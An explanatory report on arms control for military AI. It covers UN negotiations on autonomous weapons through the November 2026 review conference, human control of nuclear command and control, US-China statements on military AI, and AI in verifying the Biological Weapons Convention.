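The American vote in December 2025 reversed the position that Stewart had cited as evidence of consistency. Only Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in opposing the resolution. The text was mild, calling on members of the weapons convention to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect most countries' wish to start negotiating.

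Some countries moved in the opposite direction. India voted against the resolution in 2023 and abstained in 2024, but did neither in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which have reason to fear a Russian attack, and Ukraine, which is already fighting one, abstained in 2024 but not in 2025. Support in the committee has probably also recovered. The campaign's undated report *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives a total that matches none of the three earlier committee votes, so the report appears to date from autumn 2026.

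### The November 2026 review conference

The UN expert group had until the end of 2026 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to its mandate, as quoted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Pressure to turn those elements into a treaty grew as the deadline approached. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026, more than 70 had said so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

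Opening the group's last session, the chair described its task as "nothing less, but also nothing more," according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). The group adopted a report that September, but Løvold (2026) describes it as heavily weakened in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold, who works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

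The decision then passed to the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. In a video message, Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. Halfway through the week, 98 countries backed binding rules, by the campaign's count (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

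The United States wanted the expert group to spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument. In its working paper, it argued that existing law applied to autonomous weapons and that nobody had shown them to be inherently indiscriminate. It added that autonomous functions, used appropriately, could reduce the risk to civilians. Stewart had made a similar point about the benefits of military AI in 2023, but in April 2024 she did not use it to rule out a treaty.

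Løvold describes how supporters made concessions through the final night. A proposed "protocol", which would have been binding, became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028 and left its legal status undecided.

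Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Washington kept a veto over any binding result in this forum but did not get the five years it wanted or a commitment that the text would be non-binding. The Secretary-General's 2026 deadline will pass without treaty negotiations having even started.

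### Preparation or delay

Stewart expected common understandings to make a treaty easier to reach. The campaign feared that a voluntary text would let powerful states look responsible while putting off real limits. American policy since she left office has been closer to what the campaign feared. In 2026 the United States offered non-binding rules as a replacement for a treaty, whereas Stewart had described them as groundwork for one.

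It is much harder to show that the Declaration caused the delay. The United States opposed a binding agreement long before 2023, and in 2021 it suggested a non-binding code of conduct instead. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in 2026, so American support alone could not have produced a mandate under the consensus rule. The Declaration also does not seem to have drawn many governments away from the treaty. Austria, for example, worked on both. Human Rights Watch counted more than 100 countries in favour of a treaty in January 2024, and the campaign's figure in November 2026 was 130.

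Supporters could now negotiate outside the convention, as governments did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, or in the General Assembly, which produced the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. No single country could then block a text, but those that object could stay out. The nuclear ban had 74 members by October 2025, none of them nuclear-armed. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would have to start with the willing states, as Stewart's norms did. Members can also leave, and when the General Assembly voted on the mine ban treaty in December 2025, the United Nations noted reports that several countries intended to withdraw.

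## Human control of nuclear weapons, and AI in biological arms control

Governments agree more about human control of nuclear weapons than about how much a person must decide when an autonomous weapon attacks. The United States, Britain and France have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, and in 2024 China's leader accepted a narrower version of that promise. The difference in wording matters because a president deciding whether to launch relies on information that other people, and perhaps software, have gathered and interpreted.

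### Where AI could enter the system

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders receive warnings and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, AI's role will probably grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Warning software could sort satellite and radar data and identify a missile launch, but a mistake could start a war. Other programs could analyse an adversary's actions, compare possible responses or speed up communications. General Anthony Cotton, who commanded US nuclear forces, said AI could automate data collection and help share data with allies faster, according to Saltini and Pan's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence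 and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds a lower-risk use, predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when equipment will fail and a mistake might ground a bomber.

Suppose software mistakes a harmless heat source for a missile launch. A second program calculates where the missile will land, and a planning tool ranks responses to the supposed attack. Officers then brief the president, who may have only minutes to decide. A human still makes the final decision, but all the options are based on the first error.

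A person can still catch such a mistake if they have an independent reason to doubt it. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches that had not occurred. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. An officer who receives only a finished assessment from an AI system may have less information with which to judge it. Saltini and Pan point out that it is often hard to tell how such a system reached its conclusion, and that an adversary could compromise it through a cyberattack. They also warn that operators could make the opposite error, distrusting a working system and hesitating over a genuine warning.

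### The American pledge

In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In a 2022 joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

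The February 2023 text of the Declaration, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, used almost identical words to ask all states to do the same. The word "informing" extends human control beyond the launch order to earlier steps, which could include warning and analysis. Neither text defined which actions were critical or how closely a person had to be involved in them.

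The United States dropped the clause from the November 2023 text, so governments made no promise about nuclear weapons by endorsing the revised Declaration. Most of those that endorsed it had no nuclear weapons. The American pledge remained in force, and two of Stewart's deputies repeated it in 2024.

Paul Dean, her principal deputy, did so in May. A journalist had asked whether the speed of cyberattacks would lead Washington to take a two-track approach to human decision-making in its talks with China. Dean spoke about nuclear weapons instead. "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI," he said in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), adding that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia.

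In July Alexandra Bell, the deputy for nuclear affairs, quoted the fuller 2022 wording and called it a "clear red line". Bell (2024) said in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction* that the White House had also proposed to the other four recognised nuclear-weapon states in 2023 that a human be kept in the loop. The same package included crisis communication channels, missile launch notifications and openness about nuclear doctrine and budgets. The five states had not agreed to pursue the package.

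Stewart addressed the subject more broadly at a briefing for foreign journalists in April 2024, after discussing nuclear risks with 27 Western Hemisphere countries. She said that taking part in American-led commitments on emerging technology could help prevent "unintentional risk added into a strategic system through AI", according to the U.S. State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction in the Hemisphere* (2024). The Declaration no longer had a nuclear clause by then, so its effect on nuclear risk would have been mostly indirect. For example, better testing might prevent an error by a conventional weapon that would escalate a crisis.

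She also met technology companies and security experts in San Francisco for a private discussion that included possible AI arms control, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Hosts Convening on Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They met under the Chatham House rule, which forbids attributing remarks to individuals, so the discussion reveals little about her own position.

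On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China may have found this wording easier to accept than the Seoul summit text it had rejected two months earlier, because the Lima wording covered only the decision to use the weapons, not the actions that inform that decision. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan saw the Lima statement as evidence of a "growing international consensus" (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The statement was an important change in China's public position, but Russia was not part of it.

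### Stewart's interview in Chicago

In July 2025, six months after leaving office, Stewart attended a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts at the University of Chicago to mark the 80th anniversary of the first nuclear test. In an interview there, included in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, she named three nuclear risks: an AI decision-maker, an AI system open to cyberattack, and one that hallucinates (generates false information). A rule that humans must decide directly addresses the first risk, but the other two can still mislead the human who decides.

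Stewart said that cutting AI off entirely "is also a problem", and she did not conclude that armed forces should keep it out. She wanted them to reduce risk and build resilience as much as possible, and then wanted people to "every single second, re-evaluate and re-adapt to AI itself". She noted that the nuclear age had produced useful medicines and technologies as well as weapons, and thought AI might do the same.

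Constant adaptation, taken literally, would suit nuclear command poorly, because operators need software whose behaviour they know, and any update can introduce faults. Engineers could instead monitor a system continuously but change it only after new tests, which would be close to the Declaration's measure on testing throughout a system's life.

The US Department of Energy had called AI "the next Manhattan Project", and some commentators wanted Washington and Beijing to regulate it as governments had regulated nuclear weapons. Stewart thought the comparison was faulty. Nuclear programmes change, she said, but "it's not like the underlying capacity of the system itself evolves". Negotiators can cap warheads for a decade because a warhead remains much the same weapon. A limit based on one AI model's abilities might be of little use once the next model appears.

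*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, 2026) partly answers this by arguing that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more than how fast AI improves. Absorption is slow, so an agreement could stay useful for longer than the release of new models suggests. Some nuclear arms control also doesn't depend on stable technology. For example, a crisis hotline works whatever software each side uses, and Stewart promoted measures like this in office.

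She also feared that "arms racing" and an "unfortunate inclination to move away from regulation" would make AI's problems worse. She said that people who warn about the risks have to appeal to an audience that wants AI to give it more power. In her 2023 lecture she had hoped that isolation would deter irresponsible states. Here she was looking for arguments that would persuade leaders who wanted the technology. One such argument is accuracy, because a fast warning doesn't help a commander if it is false.

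The laureates ended their meeting with a declaration asking nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of nuclear command. They also wanted leaders to have more time to judge whether information was reliable, and at least two people to take part in any decision on nuclear use, whereas the US president can order a launch alone. Unlike a rule about who decides, more time would help leaders check whether a warning is false.

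### Transparency and the talks with China

AI can also increase nuclear danger even when it has no role in launch decisions. Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for more weapons. It depends partly on each side's confidence that it could retaliate after an attack, and the Federation of American Scientists lists the erosion of the ability to retaliate among AI's hazards. If software helped one country track another's mobile missiles, the second country might build more of them or plan to fire them sooner, even if both countries kept humans in full control of their weapons.

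Stewart's usual answer to this kind of suspicion was openness. "We see transparency as stabilizing," she told Kimball and Giacomo in April 2024, when they asked about her talks with China. On 6 November 2023 she had met Sun Xiaobo, the head of China's arms control department, in Washington for the first such talks in several years. Each side asked about the other's policies, but by her account China offered no proposals and could not answer many of the American questions.

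In February 2024 Sun proposed an agreement on no first use of nuclear weapons. Stewart wanted China to explain how its existing no-first-use policy fitted with its rapid nuclear build-up. She also asked about signs that China was preparing to launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land. China had said in 2019 that it did not need that capability, which it said would be inconsistent with no first use.

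The quality of warning software matters far more when a country plans to launch on warning, because it may fire on a false alarm that it would have discovered by waiting for an attack to land. An honest exchange about launch plans could therefore reduce the danger from AI even if neither side disclosed any software.

China had its own reasons for caution, since a country with a smaller arsenal may regard secrecy as protection against an attacker, who would have to find its weapons to destroy them. Stewart acknowledged a "fundamental disagreement over basic concepts". Her interviewers suggested that China's no-first-use proposal might show interest in reducing risk. She replied that the United States would discuss the questions it raised, but that the same conversation should cover American proposals such as launch notifications.

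Stewart questioned China's no-first-use policy, asking how a country could have one "if you just declare it" while its forces appeared to contradict it. China could ask much the same about America's promise of human control, which also needs supporting evidence if China's declaration does. Satellite photographs can reveal new missile silos, but not how far a warning officer relies on an AI system.

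Several countries that favour a treaty banning nuclear weapons raised a more basic objection at the Western Hemisphere meeting, telling Stewart that abolishing the weapons would remove the risk altogether. She saw some truth in this and called disarmament an obligation, but said "we can't wait for disarmament to start working on risk reduction". She reasoned the same way about military AI, wanting practical commitments before a treaty.

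### Whether a human in the loop is enough

A human in the loop is a person whose decision the system needs before it can act. Saltini and Pan argue that requiring one offers "little more than an illusion of safety" unless states also keep the probability of an accidental launch below a numerical limit. They take the idea from civil nuclear power. American regulators once relied mainly on lists of required safety features, but by 1986 they had also set a goal of fewer than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest, as an example, a limit of 1 in 10 million per year.

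They would estimate the risk with an event tree, which starts from a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose an AI warning system reports a false attack once every ten years. Backup sensors fail to correct one such report in 1,000, and operators fail to catch one in 100 of those that remain. The yearly risk that a false attack reaches the people drawing up a response is:

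0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

If nothing later in the chain stopped the error, that would be ten times the suggested limit. The figure also assumes that the operators judge each report independently. If automation bias led them to accept half of the false reports that got past the backup, the result would be 1 in 20,000, although a human would be in the loop in both cases.

Saltini and Pan accept that the method handles human behaviour and organisational culture poorly, and that states might be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. Rivals would also have trouble checking each other's calculations, because the data would reveal weaknesses in their most secret systems. The method seems more useful for helping a government decide which uses of AI to reject than for making promises that another government could verify.

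By the same arithmetic, AI could reduce the risk. If better software cut false alarms from one in ten years to one in a hundred, and nothing else changed, the risk would fall tenfold. The Federation of American Scientists argues that improved detection could strengthen deterrence if states manage the hazards well. Bell said that AI could give decision-makers high-quality information and open up new techniques for verifying arms control. These benefits are plausible but hard to demonstrate for a large nuclear missile attack, the event that matters most. No country has ever launched one, so engineers have to train and test warning software on simulations and ordinary missile launches.

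Human control can remain one of several safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. For warning systems, that could mean showing officers the raw sensor data, or keeping one source of warning free of AI so that they can check AI-based warnings against it.

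### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Formal nuclear arms control had weakened further by late 2026. No treaty had replaced New START, and that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference had ended without an agreed outcome. During Xi's state visit in September, Washington and Beijing nevertheless agreed to set up an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These steps resemble the risk reduction that Stewart had sought, although the published list did not mention AI in nuclear command.

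Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He did not mention nuclear weapons, though a nuclear launch would be a major military action. The agreement he described is much broader than the Lima statement, but it requires only human involvement, which is weaker than human control.

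China's written account was vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account did not mention military use. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement Bessent described would work.

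| Date | Who | What humans should control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Nuclear decisions and the actions critical to informing and executing them | Joint conference paper |
| February 2023 | United States, as a proposal to all states | The same | First text of the Declaration |
| November 2023 | Endorsing states | No nuclear clause | Revised Declaration |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement at a summit |
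| November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by Bessent's account | Human involvement in major military actions | Spoken remarks |

None of these promises is a treaty. Perry World House judged in November 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disavow AI systems that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but had not formally committed to renouncing them. It still considered AI and nuclear weapons one of the more promising areas for cooperation.

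### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors or verification system. Negotiators tried to add one, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Verification is hard because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment to make a vaccine or to grow a pathogen for a weapon.

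AI could make it easier both to violate the Biological Weapons Convention and to detect violations. A model that helps a scientist design a protein or correct a failed experiment could also help someone develop a weapon. Monitoring software could compare scientific publications, equipment purchases and satellite images, then flag activity that does not fit a country's declarations. But nearly all biological research is legitimate, so even accurate software could produce many false alarms. People would still have to investigate the flagged activity, and the convention gives no inspectors the right to do so.

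In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how it would work. Governments would have to agree on what data to supply and who would control the software, and a state suspected of a violation could dispute both.

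Stewart had worked on biological arms control for years, but she mentioned it only briefly in her April 2024 briefing. She said her bureau was trying to strengthen the convention with Ambassador Kenneth Ward and was working towards "greater implementation and appreciation of verification possibilities", but she did not connect this with AI. Trump made his proposal after both that briefing and her Chicago interview, so neither shows what she thinks of it. Researchers at the Council on Strategic Risks also study biological threats, but their conclusions may not reflect her views.
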